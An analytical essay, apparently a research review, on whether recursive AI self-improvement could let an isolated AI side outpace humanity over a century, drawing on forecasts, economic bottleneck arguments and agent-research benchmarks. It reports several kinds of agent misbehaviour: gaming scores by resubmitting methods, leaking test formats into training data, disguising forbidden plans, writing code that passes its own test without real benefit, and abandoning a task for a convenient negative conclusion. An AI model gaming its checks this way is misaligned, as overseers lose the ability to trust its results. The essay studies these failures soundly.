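These forecasts have moved in both directions. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion, 2027 was their most likely year, though their medians were later. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved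 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecast that shifts by three years after one report could shift back after another. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions.

Mowshowitz also expects fast progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He calls the move toward earlier dates "directionally correct" but complains that many people should have made it months ago, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. The forecasters have less to gain from optimism than the companies do, but their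 latest change relies heavily on data that Anthropic gave to METR.

### Closing the loop once

Forecasts like these cover only the next few years of a hundred-year race. At one new model a year, the AI side would go through a hundred generations. It could fail for decades to build a model that can improve itself without human help and still win, because it has to succeed only once.

Suppose humanity makes one year's worth of progress each year and finishes with 100. The AI side makes no progress until year *T*, when it closes the loop and starts to advance *s* times as fast as humanity. It finishes with *s*(100 − *T*), so it wins if *s* is greater than 100/(100 − *T*). That threshold is 1.25 if the loop closes in year 20, 2.5 in year 60, and 10 in year 90. The exact date therefore matters less than whether the loop closes at all, provided that the faster pace lasts. Whether it lasts depends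 on whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher resembles a small version of the race, since it compares AI alone with the best people working without AI. But the forecast date for such a researcher falls after late 2026, when the AI side stops getting human help, so its models would have to make the remaining progress alone. METR's findings are only indirect evidence that they could, because Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

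Amdahl's law also works out differently without people. In a company, if AI can't do 5% of the work, people do it and research still runs up to 20 times as fast. In the race, the AI side has no people to do that 5%, so research stops if it is essential. The AI side's best hope is that its models can do every part of the work, even if they do some parts badly. In the middle case of the AI Futures Project's latest modelling, the best AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. A field run entirely by median researchers would waste many experiments but would probably still make progress, and thousands of AI copies working for a century could make up for the waste.

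The AI side would also have to keep trying to win. Favaro and Clark warn that small faults in a model's goals could compound as models build their successors, and that sufficiently wise models might halt development. A successor that dropped the original instruction to advance technology, or judged it unsafe to build the next model, could lose to humanity even if it was capable of winning.

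## The case that self-improvement works but slows down

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, expects AI to eventually learn to improve itself without human help, but doubts that it would then run away to superintelligence. He estimates that today's feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls his version of this view *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He says an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep building models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to break all three conditions and make progress more linear than exponential.

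Several economists similarly think the gains from self-improvement are real and will continue, but they expect each gain to require more resources than the one before. They disagree with people who say AI can't advance without humans.

### Naam's five types of self-improvement

Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI has more and more autonomy, but returns still diminish. Type 5 is the runaway loop to superintelligence and would require accelerating returns.

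He sees real progress on Types 1 and 2, since AI already helps researchers and engineers inside the companies, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence of Type 3, although he mentions strong recent claims from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says there is "certainly not" clear evidence of Type 4, and he thinks Type 5 would take a major conceptual breakthrough.

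The taxonomy separates autonomy from acceleration. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI could still find each improvement harder than the last. In the hundred-year race, the AI side could therefore manage without people and still slow down.

### Good ideas get harder to find

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, asked an AI agent to speed up the training of Nanochat, his small language model. Karpathy had spent months cutting the training time to just over two hours. According to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, the agent cut it to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, and to 1 hour 39 minutes after five more. It saved about six minutes a day at first, then less than two. One week on one small model is weak evidence, but Naam and Lambert expect the same pattern on a larger scale.

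Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for the same pattern across the industry. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the difficulty grows. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* gives examples in which output grows as a power of input. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Suppose that each time an AI doubles its research ability, the next doubling requires four times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before.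 The AI keeps improving, but by the same amount each year, which is Lambert's straight line.

However, diminishing returns on a test can hide large gains in usefulness. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball describes a common rule of thumb that ten times as much compute takes a model from 90% reliability to 99%, and another ten times takes it to 99.9%. If a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right, it succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step and 90% of the time at 99.9%. AI research consists largely of long tasks like this, so a model whose scores had almost stopped rising could still be getting much better at that research.

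### Experiments need compute and calendar time

Suppose a laboratory needs three months to find out whether a new training method works, and can't design the next experiment until it sees the result. It gets four rounds a year, or 400 in a century, whether it employs a hundred researchers or a million. A larger staff could plan each round better, but it could test more methods at once only if it had enough chips.

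*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a question about two inputs to research, mental work and compute. If they are complements, adding mental work without more compute soon stops helping, just as extra cooks soon stop helping in a kitchen with one oven. If they are substitutes, clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the time each round of improvement takes is decisive, and that runaway growth is harder to achieve than many models suggest.

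Naam uses OpenAI's internal figures to show that a large increase in AI use can lead to a much smaller increase in experiments. Researchers there used 124 times as many tokens each as before, and engineers shipped about seven times as many lines of code, but researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each as the 2025 average. Naam acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison. The count also doesn't measure whether AI helped people choose better experiments, which would matter more than running extra ones.

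Adding copies of a model helps less than one might expect because they tend to think alike. Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can use 30 or 40 well, but hardly anybody could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI managers to reach the same limit.

Naam thinks that adding agents mostly makes the work faster, because the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as teams grow. An obvious counterexample is that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam replies that we can't tell what the extra agents contributed without running smaller teams on the same problem.

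### The slowest task sets the pace

A research project might take ten days, nine for writing and debugging code and one for a physical measurement. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes one day, so it can be at most ten times faster. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, with 90% of the work automated. If AI instead makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, an overall speed-up of only about five times. The measurement then takes more than half of the total time, up from a tenth.

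Economists apply the same reasoning to whole countries. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain with weak links, the tasks that slowly improving humans still do. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Jones thinks weak links will delay the effects of AI, perhaps by decades, but he doesn't think they will cancel them. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he writes, growth could exceed 5% a year. (Jones has since taken leave from Stanford University to work for Anthropic. He says the company approached him after he had finished the paper.)

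### Could AI remove the bottlenecks as well?

The main reply is that the list of tasks AI can't do keeps getting shorter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates two kinds of progress. Better efficiency lets AI do more of its existing work on the same chips, while better capability lets it take over new tasks. He finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. The acceleration happened in 49% of his simulations, which counts against confidence in either outcome.

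Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thinks that if current trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace researchers as a source of new ideas. Whitfill, an economist who works with METR, says that if only humans can ever do some necessary research tasks, those tasks will always hold back progress. Nobody has shown that such a task exists, though research taste is the usual candidate.

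A physical wait is harder to automate than a mental task, but better research can shorten it. The model Karpathy was trying to match in his project once took 168 hours to train on 32 chips, or 5,376 chip-hours. By the time his agent had finished, a training run took about 13 chip-hours. Newer chips explain some of that, and people rather than the agent found most of the improvements, but a researcher can now run hundreds of experiments in the chip-hours that one used to take. Calendar time would then limit only the experiments that have to be big.

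Forecasts of a slowdown also have a poor record. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem three years later. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and both produce results that are easy to check. Lambert would dispute the last point. He says it's easy to check whether a change lowers a model's error on one test, but that the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that people often don't find the model with the better score more useful.

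This record deserves some weight, but companies were also spending far more on chips over the same years. Naam argues that keeping up the pace has taken ever more resources. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models this kind of spending. In its model, automated research can overcome diminishing returns partly because higher output pays for more research. In the race, the AI side can't raise money or order better chips from the rest of the world, so past success at beating forecasts is weaker evidence about its future than about the real industry's.

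METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled was a serious challenge to anyone who expected a straight line. But the economist Robin Hanson lists explanations other than continuing acceleration in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a November 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. For example, the change might be a one-time jump or the result of moving compute into reinforcement learning. A one-time jump would raise the AI side's starting position in the race but wouldn't help it keep accelerating.

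### An early lead that might not last

Most of these writers make claims about years or decades, but the race lasts a century. Lambert describes "a few years", and Jones considers the next 25 to 30. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but expect economic growth of perhaps 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years. They say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100.

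This view suggests that over a hundred years, AI would take an early lead, since it works quickly and the easy improvements come first. Its progress would then level off. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, compares this kind of feedback loop to an invasive species, which multiplies rapidly until it reaches some limit.

But ideas get harder to find for people too. Humanity has kept up its pace partly by putting more people into research, and it would probably slow down if it stopped adding them. The winner therefore depends on where the AI side's research effort levels off and how long humanity can keep increasing its own.

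Suppose self-improvement quickly gives the AI side ten times humanity's present research effort, then stops adding to it because its chips are fully used and it can't improve its software any further. Humanity's effort grows 4% a year. Suppose also that each side's technology depends only on the total effort it has spent, and that a unit of effort is worth the same on both sides. Humanity then overtakes the AI side in year 93. If the AI side levels off at thirteen times humanity's present effort, it is still ahead when the race ends. If it levels off at ten times but humanity stops adding researchers after year 50, humanity finishes with about half the AI side's total effort.

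If research effort grew 4% a year for a century, it would reach about fifty times today's level. That would be difficult because demographers expect the world's population to stop growing before 2100, although better education and ordinary computers could make up some of the difference. The AI side could escape the plateau in version B if caretakers kept making chips, and in version C if robots built more factories.

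Progress can also slow down without levelling off. If it follows Lambert's straight line, the AI side keeps its lead for as long as its line is steeper than humanity's. An older post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reached a similar result by comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. Under the post's assumptions, a self-improving machine improves only slightly faster than linearly. That falls short of an explosion but might easily be enough to win the race.

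A plateau could also be temporary. Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. He sees recent AI history as a series of steep climbs, first from building larger models and then from reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer. He worries that today's models will be very good at climbing the current curve and bad at finding the next one. But finding even one new curve could end the AI side's plateau.

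The AI side might also level off at different heights in different fields. Naam expects superhuman AI in areas where a machine can check its own answers and generate unlimited practice, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. Hanson asks whether such skill transfers to other fields or whether AI needs a separate effort for each one. If it needs separate efforts, the AI side could stay ahead in software for the whole century while humanity overtook it in medicine, materials and energy. Humanity could then win without catching up in mathematics, because the race counts technology that each side can make and operate.

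## Tests of whether AI can do AI research on its own

AI agents now do some kinds of AI research as well as experts or better when a program can score the result, but they have mostly done badly when experts have to judge it. For the hundred-year race, it also matters who wrote the scoring rule, because the AI side would eventually have to write its own. It matters too whether the system that made the improvements became better at making them, because otherwise the improvement wasn't recursive.

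### RE-Bench and what has changed since

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compares AI agents with human experts on seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. Agents outscored the experts when time was short but fell behind when it was long. METR's later paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reused six of the problems. According to that paper, the experts had eight hours to get the highest score they could and were allowed to use AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people can do unaided.

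*PaperBench* (2025), which tested whether agents can reproduce published AI research, found the same pattern. In a 36-hour run, OpenAI's model o1 got most of its score in the first hour and then hardly improved. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but overtook it after 24 hours. The result suggested that the model could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't plan how to use the rest of its time.

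Agents can now make good use of much more time if they have a score to guide them. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents write training tasks for other models. On the same 24 assignments, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with three hours. The extra time mainly helped it set the right difficulty. An agent can't tell by reasoning alone how hard a task will be for another model, so it has to run that model on a draft and adjust. Other agents have since made steady progress on scored problems for two days, and in one case for eight. But few of the newer tests give people the same problem and the same amount of time, so they don't show whether or when experts would now overtake the agents.

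### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that had no ready-made score. One existing way to do this is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. One of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

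In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues ran two of these tests. In one, an AI agent had to find out whether a language model's personas, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model's accuracy drops on new data, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. It also had to explain why the method worked especially well for this type of model.

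Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, paid time on graphics chips, and access to the open web. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. They gave no advice on how to answer either question.

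The authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones.

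The agents responded badly when those ideas ran into problems. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after weak tests that relied on artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of trying something new, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

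The most lenient AI reviewer, an outside tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, though usually less firmly than the human graders did. But its reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats, narrowed their claims, and kept going. Either agent could have given the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

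Both agents also managed their resources badly. The personas agent used just over a third of its token budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly. Both agents forgot some of their instructions as the days went by. Their final papers ran past the nine-page limit, so a real conference would have rejected them without review.

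To test whether a different model and scaffold would avoid these mistakes, the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and it contributed nothing new.

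### What two rejections can show

Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. Even with a 75% success rate, both would fail about 6% of the time. Two rejections are therefore too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The logs are better evidence, because the same mistakes appeared in two pilot runs, both main runs and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

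Other features of the test could have made the agents look worse. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The original teams spent months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the expert reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

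Even if only one AI-written paper in fifty were good, thousands of copies of the AI could produce good papers every day, as long as something could pick them out. The test doesn't show whether AI reviewers could do this. One outside reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and the human graders rejected the final papers too, but a reviewer that rejected everything regardless of quality would have given the same verdicts. To find out, the AI reviewers would have to be given some excellent papers mixed in with the bad ones.

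Better results have since been reported for Station, a system in which many agents do research together. Station had previously worked only on tasks with an explicit score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a version for open-ended tasks, which adds a supervisor and a mechanism that prompts the agents to keep exploring and to reassess what they are doing. These additions address the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found. Station's developers say that the agents recovered known scientific findings and made new discoveries on five tasks. If independent experts agree with them, some of the failures in the shadow evaluations came from the scaffold, and the AI side could start the race with a better one.

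Agents also still tend to stop too soon. In early experiments for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, agents often ended a session without a complete submission, so the researchers relaunched them until the agents judged their work finished. GPT-6 Astra grades the submissions, which makes the test cheaper to run, but the results then depend on how well that model judges research.

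### Agents with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations, did far better as an automated alignment researcher. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend, and many kinds of misbehaviour already have public tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten of these, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Five copies of the model worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, a copy read the literature and the other copies' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copy used the score to plan its next attempt.

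The scoring rule was fairly hard to game. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean, which drops to zero if the score on any one test fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of about 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's math skills, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

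On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. When the team applied a leading method for each problem to models up to 4.7 times the size, the gains remained. But when the agents worked toward only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. People therefore contributed a good deal to the success by picking several different tests for each problem.

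For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat them on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of many attempts can look good by luck alone. If random variation in the score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 150 runs of an unchanged method will look more than two and a half points better than the method is.

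The team also tested whether human guidance helped. Thirty runs began with a researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which weakens the argument that agents need people's research taste, at least when the goal is fixed. But every run had access to a survey of the literature, which is largely a record of human ideas. In the work on the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which came from an existing paper.

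The team flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating and excluded them. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The AI side of the race would need its own monitors, or it could spend years building on improvements that weren't real.

In the main experiment, copies of one model did research on other, much smaller models, so the model doing the research stayed the same. In a follow-up that came closer to a self-improvement loop, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's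 full alignment training. So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger successor, but people chose both the ten problems and the audit that measured them. The experiment changed how the successor behaved but did not test whether it had become a better researcher.

Agents can improve another model's abilities in the same way. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models $500 worth of training and testing services for each of five sets of problems. Each had to improve the same weaker model by changing its training data, training settings and scaffold. Claude Opus 5 did best, raising the weaker model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 17.67% to 50.33%, and its score on a mathematics competition from 31.67% to 97.78%. The agents could use frontier models to write training data, so some of the gain may come from knowledge those models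 already had. Meng and colleagues say they haven't yet tested whether the improved systems would do better research in a further round.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. One agent works on engineering tasks that are scored automatically. A second agent reads the first one's code and results and proposes a rewrite of the code, which the system keeps only if it does better on hidden data. Each version gets the same budget for a task, so it can't win by spending more. The language models inside both agents stay fixed.

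In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own product, which had taken two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two repeat runs also made progress but kept only two and four rewrites.

The main changes were to the agent's search and memory. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, so its prompts are up to 50 times shorter and the same budget covers more attempts.

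These gains carried over to four sets of problems that were not used in the selection, including weather forecasting, where the agent had to improve a physics-based model. The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. It wrote code that scored well on its own test but brought no real benefit in use in 32% of cases, down from 55% for the original agent.

Whether this counts as recursion depends on which agent did the rewriting. The company's human-built agent did it throughout the eight days, and the agent being improved never took over. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which they put one of the improved agents in charge of rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, running each three times for 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got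 close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the runs varied too much to show a real advantage, and the team considered more runs too expensive.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the modified agent also writes further changes. The system stores many versions of a coding agent, so it can return to an older one and develop it in a different direction. It decides which versions to keep by their scores on two sets of human-written programming problems. Kirgis and colleagues note that some parts of the search process stay unchanged. An agent that programs better will probably write better changes to its own code, but a higher programming score doesn't prove that it does.

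AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves algorithms rather than itself. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator that people supply for each problem scores the results, and the search continues from the better programs. AlphaEvolve has improved mathematical and computing methods, and Chen, Wang and Qu describe some of its discoveries as being used to improve the infrastructure for building AI. It can therefore help produce a better successor, even though the model proposing the changes stays the same during the search.

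All these systems had a score to work from. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold for their open-ended research agents, it had only the logs of failed pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules around, but none of the changes seemed to fix the underlying problems.

### Training on AI-written data

A sealed-off AI side would soon train its models mostly on text that earlier models wrote. If each generation learns only from the one before, the models' output can deteriorate into narrow, distorted versions of the original material, a problem researchers call model collapse.

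As a simplified example, suppose that a model learns only the lengths of sentences in human writing, and that these follow a bell curve. Each later model fits a new curve to the lengths of 100 sentences from the previous model. A curve fitted to a sample is slightly too narrow on average, and with 100 sentences the variance (a measure of spread) shrinks by 1% each time. After 100 generations, only about 37% of it remains. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically ending up about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

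More data slows this down greatly. With a million sentences per generation, the curve would lose only about 0.01% of its variance in 100 generations. But rare material can still disappear. A fact that appears in one sentence per million has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next million, and once every model has lost it, no later model can recover it from the others' text. Real models also make mistakes that this example leaves out, and later models can learn those too.

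Keeping human data in the training set prevents most of the drift. If the 100 original sentences make up half the training data in every generation, each round halves the distance the centre had moved. After 100 generations, the centre is typically about 0.06 standard deviations from that of the original data, instead of 0.8. The rules of the race let the AI side keep the data that trained its first models, so it could include them in every generation's training. Those data would keep later models from forgetting what people knew in 2026, but they would add nothing new.

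When a model trains on its own output, any new knowledge has to come from checking that output. Suppose a model gets 10% of a set of hard problems right. If a proof checker removes every wrong answer, the next model trains only on correct ones and can do better than the first. If the checker is another model that approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, only a third of the approved answers are right. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, it may approve right and wrong answers equally often, and 10% will still be right after filtering. This explains why, as Chen, Wang and Qu report, training on a model's own output works for code and mathematics but gives worse results where nothing can check the answers.

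Recent experiments support the more hopeful cases. In Anthropic's alignment project, 74% of the methods trained a model partly on its own output, and automatic tests decided which methods to keep. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of frontier agents turned a small raw model into a general assistant that matched or beat the developer's official version on average. The agents couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher. They combined public data, reinforcement learning and several rounds of training models on their own answers. Neither project ran for close to 100 generations, and both used existing human material.

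For the AI side, training on AI-written data looks fairly safe in mathematics and software, and in engineering where caretakers or robots can measure the result. It looks much riskier for research taste. If an AI trained its successors on its own opinions about which projects were promising, they could become more confident in those opinions without getting any better at choosing projects.

### Problems with a score and problems without one

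Some open-ended problems can be turned into scored ones. The TabPFN question was open-ended, but much of it was measurable, because researchers can check whether an alarm for falling accuracy goes off at the right times. Viet Nguyen's review mentions a standard measure of this, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The agent's detector scored 0.76 on artificial shifts in the data and only 0.60 on real ones. If someone had given the agent a varied collection of real shifts and told it to raise that number, the task would have resembled those of the automated alignment researchers. That would have made up for one of the agent's main failures, which was that it didn't build itself a good test. The agent would still have had to explain why the method suited this type of model.

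On this view, the missing skill is partly the ability to turn a vague goal into a score worth pursuing. That is a narrower gap than a general lack of creativity, and perhaps an easier one to close. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, their results matter less for the next few years but more over a century, because the AI side would outgrow the tests it started with.

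AIDE² offers a small example of an agent improving a test. One of its tasks had a faulty scoring program that crashed on every case if a single case failed. The final agent patched the program so that one failure no longer crashed the rest, instead of looking for a way to exploit the fault. But fixing an ordinary bug is a different skill from noticing that a working test no longer measures anything useful.

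*EvalResearchBench* (2026) begins to examine that skill by having agents build tests. Each of nine models gets three hours, $100 for its own running costs and another $100 for trying out its test. The researchers then check how well the test measures models that the agent couldn't access while building it, and compare it with the simpler method of sampling questions from existing public sources. People still supply a description of the ability that the test should measure, which the AI side would have to come up with itself in the race.

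## How much AI speeds up the laboratories that build it

AI agents working alone have mostly failed at research whose results no program can score. In a laboratory, however, a researcher can give an agent the parts of a project it does well, write the tests it needs, and step in when it goes wrong. AI could therefore speed up its own development a good deal without being able to do research independently.

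*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates, based on an 11-week investigation, that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

### METR's access to Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff saw data that AI companies normally keep secret, including test scores for unreleased models, the compute used for each kind of training, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

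METR's access was limited. The interviews left out especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for the project. METR reached its own conclusions, but mostly from records that Anthropic supplied.

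METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, AI companies give it free access to their models. That is a weaker conflict of interest than Anthropic's, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

### Calculating the acceleration factor

An acceleration factor is the current pace of progress divided by an earlier pace, so both must be measured on the same scale. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes for each major model. The index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. It uses a method from exam design that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's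 version, the AECI, also covers models the company hasn't released.

METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

The confidence interval covers scatter in the scores but not every choice in the calculation. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from other laboratories, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

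The estimate depends on the earlier period as much as on the recent data. If 15 points a year was unusually slow for Anthropic and 20 would have been normal, the same recent trend would give an acceleration of about 1.45. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the index's reliance on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

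Unreleased models account for some of the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's number was higher because it included newer models still inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these by codename, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

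According to dprkay, two unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Leaving out unreleased models would therefore change the estimate but wouldn't remove the whole effect.

### How much of the change came from AI

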